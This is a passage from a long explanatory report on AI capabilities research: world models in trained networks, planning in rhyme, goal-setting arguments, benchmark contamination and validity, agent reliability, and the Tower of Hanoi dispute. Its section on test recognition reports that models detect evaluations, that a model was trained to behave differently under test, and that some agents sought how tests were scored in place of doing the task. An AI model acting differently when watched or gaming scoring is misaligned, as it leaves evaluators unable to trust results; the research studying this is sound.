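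*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) explains much of the failure with orbits. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, which it never did well. Liu and colleagues gave their network ordinary numbers and added noise in training so that it would learn to recover from small errors. Finally, they let it see only the last two positions.

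The limit of two positions matters because of how Newton's mechanics works. If a planet was at **r**₀ and is now at **r**₁, its next position after another short time step Δ*t* is approximately

**r**₂ = 2**r**₁ − **r**₀ + **a**(Δ*t*)²,

where **a** is the acceleration caused by the sun's gravity. Without **a**, the formula would just continue the planet's path in a straight line. To predict the curve, the network has to work out the effect of gravity, and a probe could indeed read the force from its activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999).

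When the network was given 100 positions, its activity encoded the shape of the ellipse very precisely and the force less precisely. This is closer to Kepler's description of the orbits than to Newton's later explanation of them. The network's predictions also improved, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for prediction therefore doesn't necessarily favour the deeper explanation. The two-position limit was also a big hint, since it matches the form of Newton's law. Liu and colleagues only used probes, so they didn't show that the network relied on the force it encoded.

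Vafa and colleagues also gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of planets and a few values of the force, without saying what the values measured. Most of their predictions for the missing values were poor. All three models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, so they seem not to have recognised that it applied.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models trained on ordinary text are harder to study, because nobody has a complete description of the world they are supposed to have learned. Rhyme is easier, because a poet has to think of the last word of a line before choosing the words that lead up to it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku. The lines of one couplet ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*,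 the model was already representing "rabbit" at the line break, although Anthropic had guessed that Claude wrote such lines word by word, without much forethought.

This is evidence that a network can look ahead internally, which the results on written plans could not show. It is also evidence against Kambhampati's view that models only retrieve, although choosing a word one line ahead takes very little planning.

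Studies of open models in 2026 found mixed evidence of planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) defines planning as both settling on a goal word and choosing earlier words that lead to it, as "an" leads to "elephant". It found evidence of planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that larger Qwen-3 models chose a rhyme in advance but did little to prepare for it. The researchers made the models aim for a different rhyme, then removed the last word of the resulting line and had the models finish it without intervention. The models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the earlier words in the line often did not lead them to the new one.

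Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the line break in all three model families they tested. But when they altered that activity, only Gemma-3-27B was clearly affected. The other models kept relying on the first line's rhyme word while writing the second. A probe can therefore find what looks like a plan in a model that isn't using it. Experiments that alter the activity are much better evidence of planning than probes alone.

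### A map the model can't use

An agent in an unfamiliar place has to build a world model while it is there. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this, using a hidden grid with an unrelated word on each square. The models read a long random walk through the grid, one word per step. Their internal activity came to mirror the grid, so words on neighbouring squares had similar representations.

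The models were then shown pairs of words two squares apart in the same direction and had to complete a new pair. Open models got only about 40% right on a grid of 16 squares. They did much better when told each word's coordinates, so the rule itself wasn't the main difficulty. The reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 had some success when the words were arranged in a line but did very badly on grids.

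In September 2026, Matsutani and colleagues found a partial remedy. All nine models they tested did better after seeing worked examples from other grids with different arrangements of words. The examples didn't make the internal map more accurate, but erasing it now did more damage, so the models were relying on it more. They apparently already had the information and needed examples of how to use it.

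Models may also be able to follow a changing situation without keeping an updated record of it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied models reading about objects that moved between boxes. The models gathered the relevant facts only when asked about a particular box, rather than updating a record of every box as they read.

Language models can track objects through a story very well. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) asked people and models where objects ended up in short stories. People's accuracy fell from 87% on the simplest stories to 65% on the most complicated ones they read, while two models with about 70 billion parameters stayed close to perfect. But people had at most 40 seconds to read each story, whereas a model can go back to any part of the text as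 it answers.

The Othello network has a world model and uses it, so the claim that prediction can never produce one is false. The more modest claim that good prediction doesn't guarantee a world model has held up. To show that current AI systems aren't limited in this way, researchers would have to find a system's internal model of an unfamiliar situation, alter it, and see the system's plans change to match. Matsutani and colleagues did something close to this, but with simple grids and fairly small models. None of these studies looked inside a system as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Astra also built part of its world model outside the network, in programs it wrote and corrected, and the argument about prediction doesn't rule that out.

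### Can a system without needs decide what matters?

Roli and colleagues think that programs can't improvise because nothing matters to them. They make a separate argument for this:

1. Deciding what matters requires goals of one's own.
2. Having such a goal means wanting something, and wanting requires needs.
3. Only a system that has to maintain itself, as a living thing does, has needs.
4. AI systems don't maintain themselves, so they can't decide what matters.

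In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) likewise argues that living things can set their own goals because they make themselves. This version of the argument doesn't depend on feelings, since Roli and colleagues think that even bacteria choose between actions without being aware of anything. A version that did would be much harder to test, because there is no agreed way to find out whether a machine has feelings.

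Amiri Golilarz and colleagues claim more broadly that AI systems get all their goals from outside and can't adjust or abandon a goal when conditions change. These are separate claims, because an employee can pursue an employer's goal very flexibly. The evidence is against the second claim. Models in ARC-AGI-3 were told to win but had to work out what winning meant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its goal without being asked when it decided to close its vending business, although that decision was a mistake.

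The case for a difference between organisms and AI systems is stronger when it concerns where goals come from. The agents described so far all started with a task from a person, even when they chose many of the smaller goals themselves. But that doesn't mean they can't judge what matters. An accountant doesn't need a client's tax refund but can still tell which receipts are important, because the accountant understands what the client wants.

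A defender could answer that accountants understand other people's wants because they have their own. If so, models should keep misjudging what matters to people even when they have all the information. Some of their mistakes, such as Fable 5.1's overcrowded chart, look like this. But if a lack of needs caused these mistakes, the models' judgement should not improve much while they still have no needs, and METR's staff saw clear progress in the models' evaluation designs within a year.

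It is also unclear why a goal has to come from inside. Evolution gave bacteria their need for sugar, much as developers give a model its aims. Unlike a bacterium, a model doesn't die if it fails, which may well mean that nothing is at stake for it. This could have practical effects, since a shopkeeper with rent to pay would have had a stronger reason than Claudius to refuse discounts. But a stricter procedure helped Claudius without giving it any needs.

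Researchers could test the claim about goals by giving an agent money, tools and no task, and leaving it running for several weeks. The result would count against the claim if the agent settled on an aim, kept to it as conditions changed, and gave up other rewards for it. Its training would have influenced that aim, but evolution influences an animal's aims too. None of the experiments described so far was set up this way. Roli and colleagues point out that people might not be able to control an AI that chose its own goals, which gives developers a good reason not to build one.

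The argument that intelligence requires a body is partly about how a system learns cause and effect. An article in Big Think argues that observation isn't enough. If one event always follows another, the only way to be sure that the first causes the second is to prevent the first and see what happens. This is a reasonable objection to learning only from passive data, although text also contains the results of other people's experiments. To meet the objection, a system must be able to act, but it doesn't need a body. GPT-6 Astra acted without one when it tried out keys in unfamiliar games. Physical skills are a better case for the importance of a body, because a written description of how to hold a wet glass leaves out most of what a person learns by holding one.

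## How have benchmarks overstated these abilities?

Many of the best counterexamples to claims about what machines can never do come from benchmarks. But a benchmark score can be correct and still make a model look more capable than it is. The best-documented cases of this are in coding, which researchers test far more often than bargaining or open-ended work.

### Answers that models have already seen

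Contamination is often accidental. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmark tasks and their solutions are published. SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard test of AI coding after its release in 2024, consists of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the unrepaired code, and its repair must pass tests it isn't shown. But the original human repair is public, and a model may have been trained on it.

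OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company noticed the problem. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the setting's name and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the task description.

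*BenchChecker* (2026) removed contaminated tasks and recalculated the scores. The ten best entries on SWE-bench Verified lost up to 11.8% of their success rate overall, but more than 20% on bugs that take a person one to four hours to fix. On Multi-SWE-bench, a related benchmark, the loss reached 55.9%. Memory seems to help most on the hardest problems, where success is also most impressive.

Contamination can be far worse in individual models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public models trained only to predict text, and let them keep writing after they answered each question. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write other questions from the same tests, with the answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, an older set of programming problems, and copied the typo "examble". Its average over 20 benchmarks was the highest of the four models, at 85.2%, but the lowest, at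 68.6%, when the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong. That correction is too harsh, since the model might have solved some of those questions anyway. But a comparable DeepSeek model lost only 1.5 points, so a model can score well without relying on leaked questions.

One remedy is to use new tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Leading models had at first passed only 23.3% of its public tasks, compared with 75% to 81% on the older benchmark. The new tasks were also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap. Within eight months, the best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%.

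OpenAI then checked the new benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have tests so loose that an incomplete repair can pass. Most of the other broken tasks, about a quarter of the benchmark, have misleading descriptions or tests that require details missing from the description. A model that followed only the descriptions should have struggled to score much above 75%. The score of 80.3% suggests that models guessed or remembered some of the missing details.

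Other benchmark designers keep most of their tasks private. Experts wrote 100 new tasks for *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), kept 76 of them private and checked 93 public datasets for similar tasks. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic looks for signs of memorisation in its coding results and leaves suspicious problems out of its headline scores. These methods make it much harder for a model to succeed by remembering an answer, but they don't stop developers from training it on very similar tasks.

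### Shortcuts and tests of the wrong thing

Like Clever Hans, a model can give right answers by a method that works only under the conditions of the test. A coding agent that has practised on one type of task may follow its usual approach and overlook an unusual requirement. MaxxBench tests for this by making small changes, such as requiring lowercase file names, to 89 tasks from another coding benchmark. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the changed ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some changes may have made the tasks harder for anyone. Testing programmers on both versions would show how much of the drop was due to this.

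Kimi also seems to have been exposed to some of the rules of a hidden test. When the researchers asked it to list its instructions for writing a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, it included the exact range of notes that the hidden test allowed each voice, although the instructions gave no ranges. This match alone could simply reflect the fairly standard ranges of choral voices. But in an earlier investigation, Kimi kept following a hidden rule even after the investigators had changed the task to contradict it.

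A benchmark can also be free of leaks and tricks but measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a test score supports claims about the ability the test is supposed to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences:

| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
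| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested. A human baseline from a single player, like Vending-Bench's, doesn't help much. The review covered papers published up to 2024, so practice may have improved since, and it may have missed benchmarks that companies released themselves.

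Bean and colleagues note that some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that students sit without a calculator. The numbers in the questions make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model could solve the same problems with awkward numbers. Similarly, Epoch AI points out that SWE-bench Verified mainly tests whether models can fix simple bugs in a few well-known projects. A score of 80% doesn't mean that a model can do 80% of a programmer's job.

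Bean and colleagues offer designers a checklist, which includes defining the ability precisely and studying the errors models make. It can expose gaps in a test but can't prove that the test is valid. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a statistical check. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, and their scores should be less closely linked to scores on tests of other abilities. This check could reveal a maths test that mostly measures reading, but it would be less likely to reveal a flaw that all the maths tests share, such as easy numbers.

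### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

Automatic tests check whether code works in particular cases, but a software project also needs code that its programmers can read and maintain. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written changes to three projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each change. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness.

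To make that allowance, METR also showed the maintainers human-written repairs that the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% counted as a score of 50%. On this adjusted scale, models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests.

Some of the rejected changes were just badly written, but others didn't fix the bug or broke another part of the program. The benchmark therefore overstated how much usable code these agents produced. However, the agents had only one attempt, and they might have produced better code if they could have revised it after feedback, as programmers usually can. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller study of 18 tasks, also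 found that agents' code often worked but needed more tests, documentation or tidying before anyone could use it.

Expert review is slow and expensive, so many researchers now have an AI model grade the work against a list of criteria. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge for most of its 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from a folder of conflicting emails and listings. The judge agreed with human graders on 89.9% of 278 decisions about single criteria. The human graders disagreed with 16 of its 80 fails and 12 of its 198 passes, so it was more often too harsh than too lenient. When it graded the same 40 pieces of work repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. An AI judge can assess things that automatic tests miss, but a single verdict isn't very reliable.

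### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A 90% success rate can make an agent sound more dependable than it is. If its failures are independent, its chance of getting eight jobs in a row right is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

ShellBench shows how much difference this makes in practice. In November 2026, Koc and colleagues ran 12 models in five harnesses, with three attempts at each task for every setting, which came to 53,100 runs:

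| Tasks solved | Average of all models and harnesses | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| On a single attempt | 44.4% | 62.5% |
| At least once in three attempts | 61.2% | 75.1% |
| On all three attempts | 28.2% | 48.8% |

Astra could do three quarters of the tasks if someone picked out its successful attempts, but it succeeded on every attempt at fewer than half of them. Strict grading may explain some of this inconsistency. In the restaurant task, the models together chose the right place in 522 of 531 attempts, but 331 attempts failed only because the models didn't name the files they had relied on.

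Astra tended to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. It solved about half the tasks all three times and a quarter of them never. If its failures had been purely random, with a 62.5% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have solved only 24% all three times and 5% never. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a small coding agent that tried 128 tasks eight times each, solving 10 every time and 83 never. The figure of 43% is therefore right for eight different jobs, but it may be far too low for one job repeated eight times.

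Researchers can inflate a score by reporting only the best attempts. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), counting the best of four runs instead of the average raised one agent's coding score by 19.4 percentage points. Some newer benchmarks therefore also report how many tasks an agent solves on every run. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) uses three runs, and *BC-Bench* (2026) uses five. This is an improvement, but five runs can't establish high reliability. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each run would still pass all five 59% of the time. Telling it apart from one that succeeds 99% of the time would take many more runs, which quickly becomes expensive.

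### Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

A test score is a poor guide to everyday behaviour if the model acts differently when it detects a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. Given one test and one real conversation, a model would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best. But the researchers asked directly, and models might identify tests less often unprompted.

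A model that recognises a test might behave better because someone is watching, or worse because nothing real is at stake. The evidence on how often either happens is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator refused to assess one leading model because it mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. Some agents have also looked for how a test was scored instead of just doing the task.

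METR looks for that kind of cheating by searching its records with keywords and language models, then having people review the suspicious runs. This works only when the cheating leaves visible traces. Making a model treat a test as real is harder. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers had trained to write code in a slightly different style during tests. When they pushed its internal activity towards the pattern for real use, it used the test style less. But they knew which difference to look for and had full access to the network, which outside testers usually lack.

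### Which abilities are most exposed?

Classical planning scores are probably the least likely to be overstated, because researchers can generate new problems and check the plans automatically. Even if a model recognises a disguised domain, it still has to find a plan. Lenient automatic grading is also fairly unlikely to have inflated scores for open-ended work, because people judged the results in the main studies, often harshly.

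Benchmarks are more likely to overstate bargaining ability, because most bargaining tests give each side exact goals. A model's honesty in a simulated negotiation may also be a poor guide to how it would treat a real customer.

Results on long tasks can overstate ability because grading may be lenient and agents may be inconsistent. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, and a program checks most of the results. If experts would reject many of the passing solutions, as they did with SWE-bench Verified, agents can reliably produce usable work only on much shorter tasks.

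Benchmarks can most easily overstate adaptive reasoning, because a test of it has to be unfamiliar to the model. Outsiders can't tell how much of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores came from training on similar games. A convincing test would use a kind of problem that the developers hadn't seen when they finished training the model.

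## How have benchmarks understated these abilities?

A test can make a model look worse than it is, just as leaked answers and lenient grading make it look better. The best-known dispute about this began with a June 2025 paper by Apple researchers.

### Four puzzles that grow

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted to see how reasoning models cope when a puzzle gets bigger but its rules stay the same. They used four puzzles:

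| Puzzle | What the solver has to do | Fewest moves | Where models began to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* discs from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | 7 or 8 discs |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (*n* + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
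| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Restack blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the pattern | Depended on the model and its settings |

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had to write out every move without tools. They did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. They also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, although they were well below their output limits. On the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, they failed at about the same size even when the prompt contained a method for solving the puzzle.

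Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches might be facing "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, judged the whole technology by this result in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver has to move all the smaller discs out of the way before moving the largest, then move them back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. Three discs take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

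Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that a model needs about ten tokens to write a move. A solution for 15 discs would take about 328,000 tokens, five times the models' limit of 64,000. Models sometimes stopped early and explained that the pattern continued.

The limit can't explain the failures with eight discs, though, because 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before they reached the limit, and suggests that they cut their answers short to save space. But Shojaee and colleagues report in a revised version of their paper that with eight discs, the first error typically came at around move 40. Saving space probably wouldn't cause errors so early. The revised version also drops the puzzles with more than 12 discs.

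River Crossing had a more serious problem. The original tests included unsolvable puzzles, with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. The scoring program marked every answer to these puzzles wrong, including any that correctly said the puzzle was impossible. Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles too, but replied that the models they tested had already failed with three pairs.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, and they nearly always got it right. This small test doesn't settle the argument. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common on the internet, so the models may have remembered one, as Shojaee and colleagues objected. Even so, a model that knows the method but makes a mistake at move 40 hasn't failed to find a plan.

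### What later tests left of the claim

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They let it solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time to avoid the problem of long answers, but it still failed consistently with about eight or more discs.

The results for River Crossing were very different. Gemini had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the size at which the models Apple tested had begun to fail. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but these are easier than their size suggests, because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings and no search. Gemini did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work and the solver has to search for one.

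Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation for the sudden failures on the Tower of Hanoi. They gave three models a simple rule for choosing each move and asked for the first *c* moves of a ten-disc puzzle. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew, although the models no longer had to work out what to do. Raju and Netrapalli argue that a model pays slightly too much attention to irrelevant parts of a long text, and that these small errors add up until one of them changes the answer. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate *r* and the number of ways an answer can plausibly go wrong. When there are two such ways, the chance of a fully correct answer is

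1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)).

If *r* is 0.0001, for example, the formula gives these results for complete solutions:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | Over 99% |
| 6 | 63 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 14% |
| 9 | 511 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1% |

The number of moves doubles with each disc, and the errors build up accordingly. On a chart, this looks like a sudden loss of reasoning ability at seven discs, although nothing in the formula changes there. This undermines an inference in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that tested six models on nine puzzles. The paper treated abrupt failure as a sign of pattern matching, on the grounds that real reasoning should get worse gradually.

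Raju and Netrapalli's formula fitted the results well on most of their eight tasks, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until they made the model follow a fixed method. A good fit also doesn't prove that noisy attention is the cause. Still, Apple's own finding that giving the models a plan didn't help supports this explanation, because a plan should have helped if they had failed for lack of one.

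*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measured how many steps of a plan models could carry out when the plan was given to them. The models received a list of words with a number for each, and had to keep a running total of the matching numbers as they were given words from the list. Without writing out its reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four steps at once. Its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Adding numbers is a different task from moving discs, but solving the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi takes about half as many steps as GPT-5 managed.

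By November 2025, a system built from language models had solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes more than a million moves, without an error, according to *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The system used special methods to prevent mistakes, so the result doesn't show what a model can do alone.

Apple's claim holds only in part. The reasoning models of early 2025 couldn't reliably write out long solutions, even when they had enough room, which matters to anyone who needs a long job done correctly. But the evidence for a fundamental barrier to reasoning has not held up.

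### Getting the best out of a model

Elicitation is researchers' term for trying to get a model's best performance. When elicitation is weak, a low score may reflect the prompt, the settings or the harness more than the model's ability. The same model can do much better with a harness that keeps its reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, or with one that helps it plan a negotiation.

Even a single setting can greatly change a model's benchmark results. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Shojaee and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 began to fail at Blocks World with four blocks when the temperature was zero, but didn't fail until 30 blocks when some randomness was allowed.

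The wording of a prompt can matter as much as choosing a better model. Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash multiply 7,869 by much longer numbers, then told it to write each number as a polynomial first, so that 7,869 became 7*x*³ + 8*x*² + 6*x* + 9. The powers of *x* label the digits, which makes them easier to track. With this prompt, Flash did better than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary one.

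The way a test asks for an answer can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study by Hu and Frank that tested whether language models could distinguish the correct "every child has studied" from the incorrect "every child have studied." Asking a model to pick the better sentence tests whether it can answer a question about grammar, which is a separate skill from using grammar. The models often did better when the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two sentences.

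Evaluators now have several ways to guard against weak elicitation. They can run a model in more than one harness, as Koc and colleagues did when they used five harnesses. They can also increase the amount of reasoning until the score stops improving, because a score that is still rising shows only what the model can do with that much reasoning. Reading the failed attempts can also reveal problems like the missing notes in ARC-AGI-3.

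But elicitation can give a model too much help. The polynomial prompt tells Flash which method to use, which is fair when testing whether Flash can multiply accurately but not when testing whether it can find a good method itself. Evaluators therefore have to decide which ability they are testing before they decide how much help to give.

### Unequal conditions

Comparisons with people can be unfair even when both sides get the same questions. In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested people and language models on sentences with nested clauses, such as "The pilot that the doctors near the gates know is late." The verb "is" has to agree with "pilot", although two plural nouns come between them. People did better than the models on the hardest sentences.

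Andrew Lampinen noticed that in tests on nested sentences, people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. Millière and Rathkopf report that when he made the conditions more alike by putting a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better. They also handled deeper nesting than people had been tested on, though there was no human score to compare that with. Even with similar preparation, the models' experience was not equal to people's, since they had read far more sentences than any person.

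Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, took a lesson from psychologists who study infants. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They apparently expect things to fall and just have poor control of their hands. Firestone argues that researchers should make similar allowances for machines, and gives three ways to do it, with examples from image recognition:

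- **Give the machine a human limit.** Changes too small for people to see can make a program mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers made programs look through a model of the human retina, they needed larger changes to fool them, and those changes also fooled people who saw the picture briefly.
- **Give people a machine's limit.** A program labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which seemed absurd, but it had to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with programs more often than chance would predict.
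- **Adapt the task to each.** People can recognise an object from a small piece of a picture, but if the piece gets slightly smaller, they suddenly can't. Programs seemed to get worse gradually instead. But the researchers had selected the pieces by testing people, and when others selected them by testing programs, the programs showed the same sudden drop.

Fair test conditions can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some signs but never the grammar, which made it much more likely that he was limited by his ability to learn language.

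Firestone's approach, applied to Apple's puzzles, would mean asking people to write out 1,023 moves without a board and counting a single mistake as failure. Shojaee and colleagues didn't test people, and many would surely make a mistake. Critics who expect perfection from a model may be comparing it with an idealised person. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this bias "anthropofabulation", Buckner's term for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human ability.

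### Negative results expire

A failed test is evidence about the models tested. Researchers need months to run a study and write it up, and others may cite it for years, while developers release new models every few weeks. A claim that was true of the tested models can therefore be false of the best models available by the time most people read it.

In November 2025, for example, the million-step paper stated that "state-of-the-art" models almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with up to five or six discs, but that their success fell to zero beyond that. It cited Apple's paper, which tested models from early that year. GPT-5 came out after those models and before the million-step paper.

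In October 2025, Su, Marques and colleagues, in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let models move the discs one at a time and see the result of each move. This should have made it easier to keep track, but the models got stuck in loops and failed even earlier. The finding is useful for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, the only two models that played this way, each in single runs. Su and colleagues took it as evidence that larger models alone won't produce general reasoning, but they hadn't tested any of the larger models then available.

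Utsho and colleagues included newer models, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, in their April 2026 study, but also Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 14 months old by then. They drew a conclusion about "contemporary" reasoning models in general.

Benchmark papers can also understate these abilities by extending conclusions about weaker models to stronger ones from the same period. *BeyondBench* (2025) found that most open models failed the Tower of Hanoi completely with six or more discs, and concluded that "current models" could not keep track of a complex problem. Yet GPT-5 scored 72% on the benchmark's hardest set of tasks, where most open models struggled to reach 60%.

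Some AI failures are soon overcome. In 2020, Firestone could still point out that programs able to do university mathematics sometimes failed to add 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. ARC-AGI-3 was nearly impossible for models at first, but they solved it within eight months.

Old negative results are still useful as part of a series. If several generations of models fail in the same way while improving at everything else, that is much stronger evidence of a lasting weakness than one failure. Publishing the tests makes this easier to check, because others can run them on each new model.

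### Tests that are too easy

A test can also understate ability when it is too easy. When every leading model gets nearly everything right, the benchmark is saturated, and a score gives only a lower limit on what a model can do. METR ran into this problem because its tasks could not measure time horizons above 16 hours.

Small differences near the top can conceal large ones in practice. Sinha and colleagues show this by turning LeCun's formula for compounding errors around. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* and repairs no errors has a 50% chance of completing

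ln(0.5)/ln(*p*)

steps. At 99% accuracy that is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. On a test of 100 single steps, the two models would score about 99 and 100, and a reader would conclude that they were equally good. Yet one can do a job ten times as long.

Broken tasks like those in SWE-bench Pro make this worse, because a benchmark that contains them stops being informative well before any model scores 100%. Harder tasks would help, but they are expensive to make, and few people may be able to check the answers.

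### When to believe that AI can't do something

A claim that AI can't do something should meet six conditions:

1. It names the models, their dates, the harness and how long they could reason. A claim about AI in general rests on the best models available at the time.
2. The task has a solution, and the model has enough room and time to give it.
3. The testers made a serious effort at elicitation and read the failed attempts.
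4. The evidence connects the failure to the ability in question. If a model still fails after receiving the plan, its failure doesn't show that it can't plan.
5. Any comparison with people gives them similar instructions, practice and tools, or allows for the differences.
6. "Can't" rests on more than one generation of models, or on an argument that would also apply to future ones. Otherwise, the claim should say "couldn't" and give a date.

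Apple's result would meet these conditions if it were limited to the claim that, in the first half of 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 couldn't reliably write out a correct solution to the ten-disc Tower of Hanoi without tools.
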